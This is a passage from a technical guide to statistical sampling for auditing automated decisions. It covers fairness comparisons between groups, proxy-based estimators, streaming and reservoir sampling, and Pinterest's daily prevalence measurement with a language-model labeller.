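| Wrong decisions among refusals | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| Wrong refusals among eligible claimants | 5% | 10% |

The two groups have the same error rate when the auditor counts errors among all claims. Group A has a higher rate among refusals, and group B has a higher rate among eligible claimants. An eligible person in group B is twice as likely to be refused as one in group A, so the rate among eligible claimants seems the best measure of how the office treats them. Researchers use the term "equality of opportunity" when this rate is the same for both groups. The rate among refusals is more useful to an office deciding which refusals to reopen.

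Statistical parity compares how often each group gets a particular decision, right or wrong. Here the refusal rates, 24% and 64%, are in the logs, so nobody has to review individual decisions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) estimates disparities of this kind by sending test cases to a model, and has to allow for an owner who changes the model's answers during the audit. That risk does not arise when the auditor samples decisions the system has already made.

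The auditor also has to choose whether to compare error rates by their difference or their ratio. Error rates of 1% and 3% differ by 2 percentage points, and their ratio is 3. Rates of 41% and 43% differ by the same amount, but their ratio is 1.05. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts errors or correct decisions. In the first example, the rates of correct decisions are 99% and 97%, and their ratio is 1.02.

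### Dividing the reviews between two groups

Suppose a system makes 95,000 decisions about group A, of which 1% are wrong, and 5,000 about group B, of which 3% are wrong. The auditor has 1,000 reviews and draws a simple random sample in each group. The variance of the estimated difference is

Var(*p̂*_B − *p̂*_A) = *S*_A²/*n*_A + *S*_B²/*n*_B

where the standard deviations *S*_A and *S*_B are about 0.099 and 0.171. One more review lowers this variance by about *S*_A²/*n*_A² in group A and *S*_B²/*n*_B² in group B. As with Neyman allocation, the best split makes these reductions equal, which gives

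*n*_A / *n*_B = *S*_A / *S*_B

and a variance of (*S*_A + *S*_B)²/*n*. The sizes of the groups do not matter, whereas Neyman allocation multiplies each standard deviation by the group's size.

| Division of the reviews | Group A | Group B | Standard error of the difference | Standard error of the overall rate | Chance of review in group B, relative to group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 950 | 50 | 2.43 | 0.33 | 1 |
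| Neyman, for the overall rate | 917 | 83 | 1.90 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| Compromise | 750 | 250 | 1.14 | 0.35 | 6.3 |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 19 |
| Best for the difference | 368 | 632 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 33 |

The standard errors are in percentage points. They leave out the finite-population correction, which would lower the two smallest by about 0.03 points.

With proportional sampling, the auditor finds an average of 1.5 errors in the 50 group B reviews, and about 22% of samples contain none. If the estimate equaled the true difference of 2 points, its interval would run from −2.8 to 6.8, so the auditor could not tell which group has the higher error rate. With an equal split, the interval would run from 0.3 to 3.7. But only about 62% of equal-split audits would produce an interval that excludes zero, so failing to find a disparity is weak evidence that none exists.

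The equal split is a good default for comparing two groups. It requires no guess about the standard deviations, and its variance is never more than twice the minimum. Here it is only 7% above the minimum. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) draws half of each audit sample from each group in its experiments, regardless of the groups' shares of the population.

If the overall rate also matters, the compromise in the table is better. Compared with proportional sampling, it more than halves the standard error of the difference and raises that of the overall rate by only 0.02 points. Adaptive allocation won't produce such a compromise unless someone changes its target. The method of Morikawa and colleagues converges to Neyman allocation, so with demographic groups as strata it would approach 917 and 83 reviews.

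When the auditor compares several groups with the same reference group, each review in the reference group is used in every comparison. If the standard deviations are equal, the auditor minimises the sum of the variances for *k* comparisons by giving the reference group √*k* times as many reviews as each other group. With four comparisons, the reference group gets twice as many.

### What OPAL optimises

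The best split is different when the disparity is measured as an odds ratio, which is one group's odds of an error, *p*/(1 − *p*), divided by the other's. OPAL, Ma and Candès's method, minimises the variance of the logarithm of this ratio by choosing which cases people should label.

A small change in *p* changes the log odds by 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)] times as much, which is 1/*S*². Each group therefore contributes (*S*²/*n*)/*S*⁴, or 1/(*nS*²), to the variance, and the best split is

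*n*_A / *n*_B = *S*_B / *S*_A

The best split for estimating the odds ratio gives group A 632 reviews and group B 368, exactly the reverse of the best split for the difference. The precision of the odds ratio depends on the relative precision of each rate, and a rate of 1% is harder to estimate to within a tenth of its value than a rate of 3%. An auditor should therefore decide which measure to report before dividing the reviews.

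OPAL applies the same principle to individual cases and uses predictions in the estimate. A case's contribution to the variance is its expected squared prediction error, divided by the square of its group's share of the population times *p*(1 − *p*) for that group. OPAL fits a smooth curve that turns a model's uncertainty into a probability of review, because setting every case's probability separately would make the design sensitive to noisy scores. A shortened version of the formula in the paper leaves out the group's share, so an auditor who used it to divide reviews between groups would give the smaller group too few reviews.

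Ma and Candès tested OPAL on disease rates, which involve the same mathematics as error rates. One test used 19,596 chest X-ray records to compare how common an enlarged heart was in patients under 40 and in older patients. The condition was present in 575 of 4,063 records for the younger group and 5,957 of 15,533 for the older group, an odds ratio of 0.265. Across 500 simulated audits at each budget, OPAL reached an effective sample size nearly three times the number of labels.

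Much of this gain probably comes from how the labels are divided between age groups. The baseline was simple random sampling, which takes only about 21% of its labels from younger patients. By the formula above, an equal split would give an effective sample size of about 1.8 times the number of labels, even without predictions. Ma and Candès acknowledge that unequal group sizes inflate OPAL's advantage over this baseline in their simulations.

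### A score that works less well for one group

The second test was harder. It compared the odds of an aggressive subtype of breast cancer among 182 Black and 750 White patients, using predictions from a model that read tissue images. The model was about 80% accurate, but a model that never predicted the subtype would have been right for about 83% of the patients. It also missed many cases among Black patients. Labelling in proportion to the model's uncertainty gave an effective sample size about equal to the number of labels, so using the predictions added almost nothing. OPAL did better, especially with more labels.

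The same weakness can affect an audit that uses one risk score for everyone. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 decisions and 300 errors, and the score flags 1,000 decisions in each group as risky. The auditor reviews 150 flagged decisions and 350 unflagged ones in each group, which is close to the best split for group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 1,000 flagged decisions | 200 | 50 |
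| Errors among the other 9,000 | 100 | 250 |
| Standard error, simple random sample of 500 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Standard error, 150 flagged and 350 others | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Both estimates are unbiased, but risk-weighting makes group A's more precise and group B's less precise. Group B would need about 910 reviews, divided in the same way, to match group A's precision.

The auditor can avoid the loss by using past reviews to estimate, separately for each group, how scores relate to errors. In group B, the best division then gives a standard error of 0.76 points, so using the score no longer reduces precision, though it barely improves it. Without this step, the group that the system serves worst may have the least precise estimate, and readers may take its wide interval as a sign that nothing is wrong.

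### When only a review can establish eligibility

For wrongful refusals among eligible people, the auditor needs a ratio estimator in each group, because the number of eligible people is also unknown.

If a share *e* of a group's claimants is eligible and the office refuses a share *r* of those, a simple random sample of *n* claims contains about *ne* eligible people. The variance of the estimated *r* is about *r*(1 − *r*)/(*ne*), so the best number of reviews in each group is proportional to √[*r*(1 − *r*)/*e*]. In the benefits example, this gives group A about 340 of 1,000 reviews and group B about 660. If everyone were eligible, the split would be about 420 and 580. A group with few eligible claimants needs more reviews, but the auditor has to estimate *e* from earlier audits or a pilot.

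Tax enforcement has a similar problem. The tax authority decides whether to audit a return, and only an audit reveals how much tax the person underreported. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used data on about 148 million US tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. The study also used 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014, for which the IRS had drawn stratified random samples of taxpayers.

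They combined the two sources with Bayes' rule:

P(audited | group, underreporting) = P(audited | group) × P(underreporting | audited, group) / P(underreporting | group)

Suppose the IRS audits 2% of a group, 30% of those audited turn out to have underreported a large amount, and 10% of the whole group underreported that much. The audit rate among the large underreporters is then 0.02 × 0.30/0.10, or 6%. Ordinary audits can supply the first two numbers, but estimating the third requires a random sample.

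Elzayn and colleagues focused on people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. At every level of underreported tax, they estimated a higher audit rate for Black claimants than for others. Differences in underreporting therefore could not explain the whole disparity.

### Estimating group membership from a proxy

The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black, *b*ᵢ, from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then used two estimators of the disparity. The probabilistic estimator weights each taxpayer's outcome *y*ᵢ by *b*ᵢ to calculate the rate for Black taxpayers, Σ *b*ᵢ*y*ᵢ/Σ *b*ᵢ, and uses 1 − *b*ᵢ in place of *b*ᵢ to calculate the rate for everyone else. The linear estimator is the slope of a straight line fitted to *y*ᵢ against *b*ᵢ. In a sampling audit, both estimators would also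 have to use the design weights.

The probabilistic and linear estimators can give very different answers. Suppose half of all decisions concern a neighbourhood where 80% of people belong to group B, and half concern one where 20% do. The error rates are 2.6% in the first neighbourhood and 1.4% in the second. The probabilistic estimator gives 2.36% for group B and 1.64% for group A, a difference of 0.72 points. The linear estimator gives a difference of (2.6 − 1.4)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 2 points.

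Both answers fit the data. If errors depend only on the neighbourhood, the true difference is 0.72 points. If they depend only on group membership, with rates of 3% and 1%, it is 2 points. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, in large samples and with accurate probabilities, the true difference lies between the two estimates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same *b*ᵢ, members of the group must have a higher average error rate, and within each group, the average error rate must rise with *b*ᵢ. The estimates also bound the true difference if both relationships are reversed.

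For tax audits, the disparity estimates were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, meaning the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. To check the conditions, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include race. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for people claiming the credit. For people not claiming it, the researchers could not confirm the second condition, and the true disparity in the matched records was slightly above the linear estimate. Auditors should therefore check the conditions separately for each population they report on.

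Using a proxy also reduces precision. With 500 reviews in each of the two neighbourhoods, the linear estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 0.88 for the equal split when membership is known. Reviewing only people who almost certainly belong to the group can exclude most of its members. Only 4.4% of taxpayers had an estimated probability of 90% or more of being Black, and if the probabilities are accurate, those taxpayers include only about a third of Black taxpayers. Errors may be more or less common among the other Black taxpayers, so people with lower estimated probabilities need a positive inclusion probability too.

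### Groups that intersect

The average disparity across a large group can hide much larger disparities within it. Among unmarried men who claimed the credit and had dependents, Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the audit rate for Black men was more than 4 percentage points higher than for other men. They could study such narrow groups because the records show whether the IRS audited each return.

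When auditors have to review decisions to find errors, the number of reviews they can do limits how many groups they can compare. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 cells, so 1,000 reviews allow only 25 per cell. If the true error rate is 3% in every cell, nearly half of the cells will have no observed errors, while the highest observed rate will average about 12%. The largest gap between two cells will therefore average about 12 percentage points even though no disparity exists.

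This is a problem for any audit that reports the largest gap between groups, which is the quantity Ajarra and Basu estimate. The auditor can limit it by choosing a few intersections before drawing the sample and giving each enough reviews. For the remaining cells, the auditor may have to rely on a model, as with a language that has few reviews.

When groups overlap, one review can count towards more than one group. Ma and Candès suggest drawing a separate sample for each group and labelling every case that either draw selects. If a decision about an older woman has a 2% chance of selection in the draw for women and a 10% chance in the draw for older people, its inclusion probability is 0.02 + 0.10 − 0.02 × 0.10, or 11.8%. Its label counts in the estimates for both groups, with a weight of 1/0.118.

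When the auditor compares two overlapping groups, an error in the overlap raises both rates, so its effects on the difference between them partly cancel out. Ma and Candès's variance formula for this case adds the two effects where it should subtract them. An auditor who used the formula as printed would review extra decisions in the overlap, although those decisions usually provide the least information about the disparity.

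### Testing for a disparity as reviews arrive

Chugg and colleagues use betting, as in the risk-limiting financial audits, to test whether two groups have the same average outcome. At each step, the auditor examines one decision from each group, so the sample is split equally, and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(*y*_B − *y*_A). The auditor rejects equality at the 5% level once wealth reaches 20.

The test can be slow when errors are rare. With error rates of 1% in group A and 3% in group B and a bet of λ = ½, wealth grows by half when only group B's decision is wrong, halves when only group A's is wrong, and stays the same for about 96% of pairs. Reaching a wealth of 20 would take at least 560 pairs on average, or more than 1,100 reviews, and an auditor who has to learn the right bet during the test would need more.

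Unequal sampling probabilities within a group slow the test, because large weights require small bets. Doubling the largest weight roughly quadruples Chugg and colleagues' upper bound on the average number of steps. Oversampling a whole group does not slow the test, because all decisions within the group still have equal weights.

Two groups rarely have exactly the same error rate, so an auditor may want to know only whether the disparity exceeds some tolerance. The method can test this, but it takes longer when the true disparity is closer to the tolerance. Testing whether a 6-point disparity exceeds 3 points takes roughly four times as long as testing whether it exceeds zero.

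The experiments used existing data, including credit defaults with a disparity of about 3 points and health insurance with one of about 6. The researchers compared betting with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how often chance alone would produce such a large difference. Repeating a permutation test after every batch without a correction raised far too many false alarms, and the corrected version was usually slower than betting. When the researchers sampled people in the insurance data at different rates by region, betting took longer than it did with uniform sampling, but less time than the corrected permutation tests took with uniform samples.

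### The burden on the people examined

Oversampling exposes members of a small group to more scrutiny, which may itself be unequal treatment. In the example with 1,000 reviews, the equal split makes someone in group B 19 times as likely to be reviewed as someone in group A. That ratio is larger than the one Elzayn and colleagues found in tax audits.

How serious this is depends on what a review involves. The IRS typically freezes the refunds of the lowest-income taxpayers during an audit, and people who do not respond usually lose the benefits they claimed. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* warns that tax audits can be a significant financial burden. But a reviewer who works from the existing file need not contact the person or delay a payment. The remaining harm is a loss of privacy, which is much smaller.

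Reviews can also benefit group B, because the equal split finds about 15 errors there instead of 1.5, and the organisation can correct them. This helps people the system wrongly refused, but people it overpaid may have to return the money. An organisation could agree beforehand not to recover overpayments it discovers only through the sample.

A small random sample can reveal unfairness in a much larger number of decisions. Research audits made up only about 2% of IRS audits for 2014, but Elzayn and colleagues used them to simulate other ways of selecting returns. They found that targeting all underreported tax, instead of mainly overclaimed credits, would reduce the share of audited taxpayers who are Black.

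These replies justify some oversampling, but not necessarily the most precise design. Moving from the equal split to the most precise one lowers the standard error of the difference by only 0.03 points but raises the relative chance of review in group B from 19 to 33. If reviews are intrusive, the compromise with 250 reviews in group B seems easier to defend.

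## Drawing the sample while decisions are being made

In a live system, reviewers have to start work while decisions are still being made. An auditor who wants to set each inclusion probability to *n* × *z*ᵢ / Σ *z*ⱼ does not yet know the final number of decisions, the total of the size measures or the scores of future cases. *Sequential Spatially Balanced Sampling* (2021) notes that the population size is often unknown in a stream, and that the software has to accept or refuse each unit before moving on to the next.

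Auditors should usually wait until the month is over if they can, because all the earlier designs then apply. Waiting may not be possible if posts disappear, wrong refusals need quick correction, or reviewers need a steady supply of work.

### An independent draw for each decision

Poisson sampling suits a stream because each draw is separate. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, describe the steps for training a classifier, and an audit can use the same ones:

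1. A decision arrives with its score.
2. The software computes an inclusion probability from the score and from anything recorded so far.
3. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and sends the decision to a reviewer if the number is below that probability.
4. It logs the probability, whose inverse is the design weight.

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) allows the probability of drawing a case to depend on all earlier cases, draws and findings, and on all the information the software has about the current case. Given that information, the draw must be independent of whether the current decision is wrong.

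Let πₜ be the probability of drawing decision *t*. The average of δₜ*y*ₜ/πₜ over that draw is *y*ₜ, whatever happened earlier. The sum of these terms is therefore also correct on average, even though earlier draws and findings influenced πₜ. This remains true if early findings lead engineers to repair the system halfway through the month, because the sum estimates the errors that actually occurred.

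The estimation error here is a martingale, a running total whose next change always averages zero. Zrnic and Candès use this property to derive confidence intervals for large samples. They also require the variance of the individual terms to stabilize, which may not happen if the software keeps changing its sampling rule.

The number of reviews still varies. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* gives a general limit on the overrun. With 100,000 decisions and a rate of 1%, under this limit there is at least a 95% chance that the number of reviews stays below about 1,390. The actual 95% limit is about 1,050. The general limit is higher because its formula doesn't account for how small the probabilities are.

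### A day on which volume doubles

Suppose an office expects 10,000 decisions in a ten-hour day and can review 100 of them, so the software starts with a rate of 1%. Volume turns out to be twice as high. After two hours, 4,000 decisions have arrived and reviewers have received 40 of them, the average number at a 1% rate. At that pace, another 16,000 decisions would arrive by the end of the day, so the software divides the remaining 60 reviews by 16,000 and lowers the rate to 0.375%. The rush also causes more errors later in the day.

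| Part of the day | Decisions | Wrong decisions | Inclusion probability | Design weight | Average number of reviews | Average number of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Other eight hours | 16,000 | 480 | 0.375% | 266.7 | 60 | 1.8 |
| All | 20,000 | 520 | | | 100 | 2.2 |

The weighted errors average 0.4 × 100 + 1.8 × 266.7 = 520, which gives the true rate of 2.6%. An auditor who gave all 100 reviews the same weight of 200 would estimate 2.2%, because the first two hours, when errors were rarer, are overrepresented in the sample.

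If the first two hours had used 47 reviews, the software could have set a new sampling rate by dividing the remaining 53 by the forecast of 16,000 decisions. The estimate would still be unbiased, because the new rate depends only on the past. An error in the forecast would change the number of reviews but not the average estimate.

Zrnic and Candès control the review budget continuously. They let an allowance grow in proportion to the number of decisions so far, subtract the reviews already used, and cap the probability of reviewing the next decision at the difference. On its own, this cap can leave some decisions with no chance of review. At a review rate of 1%, for example, the allowance at the 250th decision is 2.5 reviews, so the cap falls to zero if reviewers have already received three cases. The published algorithm avoids this by averaging the capped probability with the uniform 1%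 rate, weighted equally by default, so no probability falls below 0.5%.

Ma and Candès limit each selection probability to what is left of the total budget. An auditor who uses such a limit needs a reserve, because decisions that arrive after the budget runs out have no chance of being selected.

The allowance also requires a forecast of the stream's length. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), a method for deciding when to ask people for labels while a model adapts to new data, uses a target rate instead. It tracks a "budget debt", the difference between the number of labels the target rate would have used so far and the number used, and adjusts the rate accordingly. An audit could use the same rule as long as it kept every selection probability above a set minimum.

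### Exact budgets and randomised rounding

An office with a fixed team may want exactly 100 reviews. *Active Hypothesis Testing under Computational Budgets* (2025) achieves an exact number by linking the draws through a single random number *U* between 0 and 1. The usual method adds up the inclusion probabilities along the list and selects the decisions at which the running total passes *U*, *U* + 1, *U* + 2 and so on. Each decision keeps its own probability, and the number of reviews never differs from the running total by more than one. But the first selection largely determines the later ones, so the auditor can no longer use findings to change the later probabilities.

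Many systems deliver decisions in batches, and 10% of a batch is rarely a whole number. In *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) round the number of reviews up or down at random. For a batch of 504 cases, the target is 50.4 reviews. The computer chooses 51 with probability 0.4 and 50 with probability 0.6, then draws that many cases uniformly. Each case's chance of being reviewed is (0.4 × 51 + 0.6 × 50)/504, which is exactly 10%.

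Random rounding makes the most difference in small batches. In a batch of nine, always rounding down would mean no reviews. Random rounding selects one decision for review in 90% of such batches, and the design weight is 10. An auditor who instead divided the batch size by the actual number of reviews would use a weight of 9 and underestimate the errors by 10% on average, because one batch in ten has no review.

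Zhang and colleagues use the reviews to decide which of an AI model's labels for cells in tissue images a pathologist doesn't need to check. The model's scores for each batch must be final before the sample is drawn. Reviews of a random tenth of the batch then determine how readily the software accepts labels in the next one. The guarantee depends only on the random draw, so it holds in the long run no matter how the cells change between batches.

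In tests on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, up to 70% of cells skipped expert review, and the cumulative error stayed below the 10% target. This error is the share of all cells that received a wrong automatic label, so if 70% of cells skip review, a 10% error would mean that one in seven accepted labels is wrong. These tests used reference labels derived from gene activity instead of pathologists' reviews.

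### Weighted reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling gives a fixed number of reviews, *m*, without a forecast of the volume. For each decision with weight *w*, the computer draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and calculates a key:

key = −log(*U*)/*w*

The reservoir holds the *m* decisions with the smallest keys so far. When a new decision has a smaller key than the largest one in the reservoir, it replaces the decision with that largest key. *Weighted Sampling Without Replacement from Data Streams* (2015) credits the method to Efraimidis and Spirakis, who used *U*^(1/*w*) as the key and kept the decisions with the largest keys, which selects the same sample.

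A large weight makes a small key more likely. The key is below a cut-off τ whenever *U* exceeds exp(−*w*τ), so

P(key < τ) = 1 − exp(−*w*τ)

This is the approximate inclusion probability once the computer knows the cut-off. In the following example, five decisions arrive and the reservoir holds three.

| Decision | Weight | *U* | Key | In the sample | Probability with τ = 0.357 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
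| A | 10 | 0.30 | 0.120 | Yes | 0.972 |
| B | 4 | 0.55 | 0.149 | Yes | 0.760 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 0.536 | No | |
| D | 2 | 0.60 | 0.255 | Yes | 0.510 |
| E | 1 | 0.70 | 0.357 | No | |

The cut-off here is the smallest key outside the sample, which belongs to E. If a reviewer finds that D is wrong, this counts as 1/0.510, or 1.96 errors. The probability is close to *w*τ when *w*τ is small, but not for heavy items. For A, *w*τ is 3.57, so using it as the probability would give a weight of 0.28 instead of 1.03.

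Pinterest takes the largest key inside the sample as the cut-off, which here is D's 0.255. That makes every probability slightly too low. If all weights are equal, the estimated total is too high by a factor of *m*/(*m* − 1) on average. The overestimate is 50% for a sample of three and 0.01% for a sample of 10,000, and most of it cancels in a ratio estimator.

Reservoir sampling works poorly when reviews start immediately, because a decision in the reservoir at noon may be replaced by evening. With equal weights, a reservoir of size *m* admits about *m*(1 + ln(*N*/*m*)) of *N* decisions in total. That is about 5,600 for a reservoir of 1,000 and a total of 100,000 decisions, so reviewers who started at once would do most of their work on cases that later drop out. Entries become rare towards the end, and software for equal weights can draw at random how many items to skip before the next one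 (*Communication-Efficient (Weighted) Reservoir Sampling from Fully Distributed Data Streams*, 2019).

### Adaptive threshold sampling

Ting (2018), in *Adaptive threshold sampling and unbiased estimation*, treats independent draws and reservoirs as cases of one scheme. Each decision gets a random number and enters the sample if that number is below a threshold, which may depend on the data. The auditor can still use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator as if the draws had been independent, provided that a sampled decision's own random number did not influence the threshold.

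Because of this condition, the cut-off for a reservoir is the smallest key outside the sample, which here is E's. A, B or D could have had any key smaller than E's without changing the cut-off. The largest key inside the sample does not meet the condition, because it belongs to a sampled decision.

With a valid threshold and at least two sampled decisions, the auditor can also estimate the variance without joint probabilities. For yes-or-no findings, the estimate is

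Σ *y*ᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ²

where the sum runs over the sample and πᵢ is the probability at the observed threshold.

The theory also covers rules for when volume is hard to predict. For example, the software could queue every decision whose random number is below 2%. Whenever the queue exceeds 1,000 decisions, the software halves the threshold and drops the decisions whose numbers are above the new one. If the threshold is 1% at the end of the month, the auditor can use 1% as the selection probability for every decision, including those made before the threshold was halved.

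Ting also describes a rule that fails, in which an auditor reviews decisions in order of their random numbers and stops once the estimated error in the result looks small enough. The findings in the sample then determine the threshold, so the estimate may be biased. An auditor who wants to stop early needs a confidence sequence.

### Shortcuts that fail

Reviewing only the first cases each day can bias the estimated error rate. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions a day. The first 2,000 are simple renewals left over from the night, and 4 of them are wrong. The other 8,000 include 116 errors, so the true error rate is 1.2%. An auditor who reviews the first 100 cases every morning will estimate 0.2% on average. Reviewing for more days makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it.

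Taking every hundredth case can make an estimate much less precise when errors recur at regular intervals. Suppose a system handles files in cycles of 50, and a timeout makes the last file in each cycle wrong 60% of the time. All other files are right, so the error rate is again 1.2%. If the auditor takes every hundredth file from a random starting point, 98 of the 100 possible starts miss the faulty position and give an estimate of zero. The other two give about 60%. The average across all starts is correct, but the standard error is 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for a simple random sample of 1,000.

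*On the variance of subset sum estimation* makes the same objection to systematic selection from streams. The order of the items can create strong correlations, which prevent good confidence intervals. The usual remedy is to shuffle the items first. An auditor sampling decisions as they are made cannot do that, but can avoid the problem by drawing each one independently.

Replacing a sampled decision after someone has looked at the case can bias the estimated error rate. Suppose 1.2% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers return half of the correct ones they receive because there is "nothing to see". If the software sends replacements, the share of errors among the completed reviews rises to about 2.4%. A manager who asks for a new draw whenever a case looks embarrassing biases the estimate downward. The software should therefore allow only one draw per decision and log it before anyone opens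 the file.

### Late reviews, changing scores and missing scores

Reviews often arrive late, and difficult cases tend to take longest. Suppose 100 decisions from one day enter the sample with equal weights. Reviewers finish 80 easy cases by the next morning and find one error, then take a week to finish the other 20 and find three more. The estimated error rate is 1.25% after a day and 4% after a week. An auditor should treat a day's figure as provisional until reviewers have finished that day's whole sample. Late findings do not bias the draw, as long as the software sets each selection probability from the findings it already has.

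If a risk score changes after the draw, the auditor still has to calculate the weights from the old score. Suppose a decision had a 1% chance of selection, and the new score would have given it a 4% chance. An error in that decision counts as 100 errors, and using the new score would wrongly reduce that to 25.

Updating the audited system itself changes the error rate that the auditor is measuring. Suppose engineers update the system after 40,000 of the month's 100,000 decisions, and the error rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. The monthly rate of 1.3% is correct but describes neither version. The auditor can report the two periods separately, but with 400 and 600 reviews, the difference of 0.5 percentage points has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Checking whether an update raised the error rate takes a much larger sample than estimating the monthly rate.

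New content may not have a score yet, and if the software treats a missing score as zero, that content has no chance of selection. Pinterest substitutes a value such as the day's median score and adds a small constant to every score. A live draw would have to use the previous day's median. The constant keeps every probability positive but offers little protection against extreme weights, so a defensive mixture would be safer. In Pinterest's simulation the constant is one millionth, which would make an item with a score of zero 200,000 times less likely to be sampled than an equally popular item with a score of 0.2.

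### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has run a sampling system every day for more than a year. As Dobi and colleagues describe it, the system estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that go to content violating a given policy. The frame is everything that received at least one view that day. Each item gets the weight

*w* = *C*^ν × (*s*^γ + ε)

where *C* is its number of views, *s* its risk score and ε the small constant. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and the score affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The computer draws the sample with a weighted reservoir and stores the cut-off.

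A ratio estimator then divides the weighted views of violating items by the weighted views of all sampled items. With both exponents at 1, an item's views appear in both its value and its selection probability, so they cancel. For all but the most heavily viewed items, the estimate is therefore close to

Σ *y*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + ε) / Σ 1/(*s*ᵢ + ε)

Suppose a sample has five items with scores *s* of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first violates the policy. The sum of 1/*s* is 23.25, and the violating item contributes 1.25. The estimated prevalence is 1.25/23.25, or 5.4%, although violations make up 20% of the sample.

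The same sample provides estimates for countries, parts of the app and content of different ages. For each sampled item, the system stores how many views came from each segment, and a segment's estimate uses that number in place of the item's total views. If an item had 700 views in one country and 300 in another, one label serves both estimates. However, the design does not oversample small segments. In the simulation, 10,000 sampled items included about 190 violations, so a country with 1% of the views and separate content would have about two of them.

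When Pinterest changes the model that produces the risk scores, staff calculate the estimate with both the old and the new scores. The two results should agree within their sampling error. Dobi and colleagues report that the width of the intervals changed modestly and the level of the estimate did not shift.

### Choosing the sample size and the exponents

Dobi and colleagues set up the sample for a new policy in four steps:

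1. Staff choose the smallest week-to-week change they want to detect and guess the prevalence. From these they calculate the required interval width and effective sample size.
2. They start with ν = 1 and try γ = 0 and γ = 1.
3. They run both versions for a few days, recording the effective sample size, the number of violations and the interval width.
4. They increase γ until the sample contains enough violations, as long as the effective sample size stays above its target.

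The calculation in the first step compares two seven-day averages. If each daily estimate has a margin of error of *h*, the smallest relative change that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 0.76 × *h*/prevalence. Detecting a 10% relative change at a prevalence of 0.5% therefore requires an *h* of about 0.066 percentage points, or an effective sample size of about 44,000 a day.

The limit in the fourth step can require far more labels than necessary, because Kish's formula leaves out the link between scores and violations. In the simulation, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 reduced Kish's figure to 43% of the sample, even though the interval became 46% narrower. Reaching the target of 44,000 would take over 100,000 labels a day by Kish's figure, but about 13,000 would be enough judging by the interval width. Since staff already record the interval width, it would be the better guide.

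In typical configurations for three policy areas, Pinterest labels 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 items a day and can detect weekly changes of 5%, 6% and 6.5%. The formula assumes that daily estimates vary independently, but changes in popular topics can affect several days at once. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat it as a best case and check it against past data. Outsiders cannot repeat that check, because Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential.

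### A language model as labeller

People could not label that many items every day, so a language model reads each item with the written policy and returns a label, a reason and a confidence level. This costs about 95% less per label than human review. Before Pinterest publishes a new measure, the model's results must be close enough to the majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people check a random subsample of the daily items.

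As with mistaken human reviews, false positives matter most when violations are rare. If the model finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other content, a true prevalence of 0.1% will be measured as 0.19%, almost twice as high. A larger sample would narrow the interval around this estimate but wouldn't correct the error.

If staff know both rates, they can correct the result with the formula that Sadinle and colleagues use for product catalogues. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias approaches the smallest change that staff want to detect. For a measured prevalence of 0.1%, the limit on the false positive rate is 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless items and find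 that the model had flagged none of them.

Test sets labelled by experts cannot replace these checks. In one policy area, a majority vote of three models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, so the reviewer's rate must have been at least 2.7%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that would produce at least 27 false alarms for every real violation. The test set presumably contains far more borderline cases than the daily sample.

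Replacing the model can also change the measured prevalence. On the same test set, the share of violations was 14 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 4.6 than with the human reviewer, and 4 points higher with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pinterest therefore tests every new version before using it.

When prevalence appears to jump, staff rerun the labels and send experts the violations that most influence the estimate. This is a sensible way to find false alarms, but it could bias the published series. The experts' checks can lower high estimates, while nobody checks low estimates for missed violations. Corrections based on the random subsample would not have this bias, because people check those items regardless of the day's estimate.

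## One sample to catch errors and to measure them

Most organisations that pay for reviews want both to learn their error rate and to correct the wrong decisions that reviewers find. One sample can serve both aims, but it cannot be the best possible sample for each.

### Why the two aims conflict

If decision *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of being wrong and a chance πᵢ of being reviewed, a sample finds Σ πᵢ*p*ᵢ errors on average. With *n* reviews, this sum is largest when the auditor always reviews the *n* decisions with the highest *p*ᵢ and never the others. Shifting any probability of review from a riskier decision to a safer one lowers the sum.

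The expected variance of the estimated number of errors under Poisson sampling is Σ *p*ᵢ(1/πᵢ − 1). It grows without limit as the inclusion probability of any decision that might be wrong approaches zero, and at zero the estimate becomes biased. In the running example, reviewing only the high band shows only that the system's error rate is between 0.3% and 99.3%, because nobody has reviewed the other 99,000 decisions.

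### Three ways to combine them

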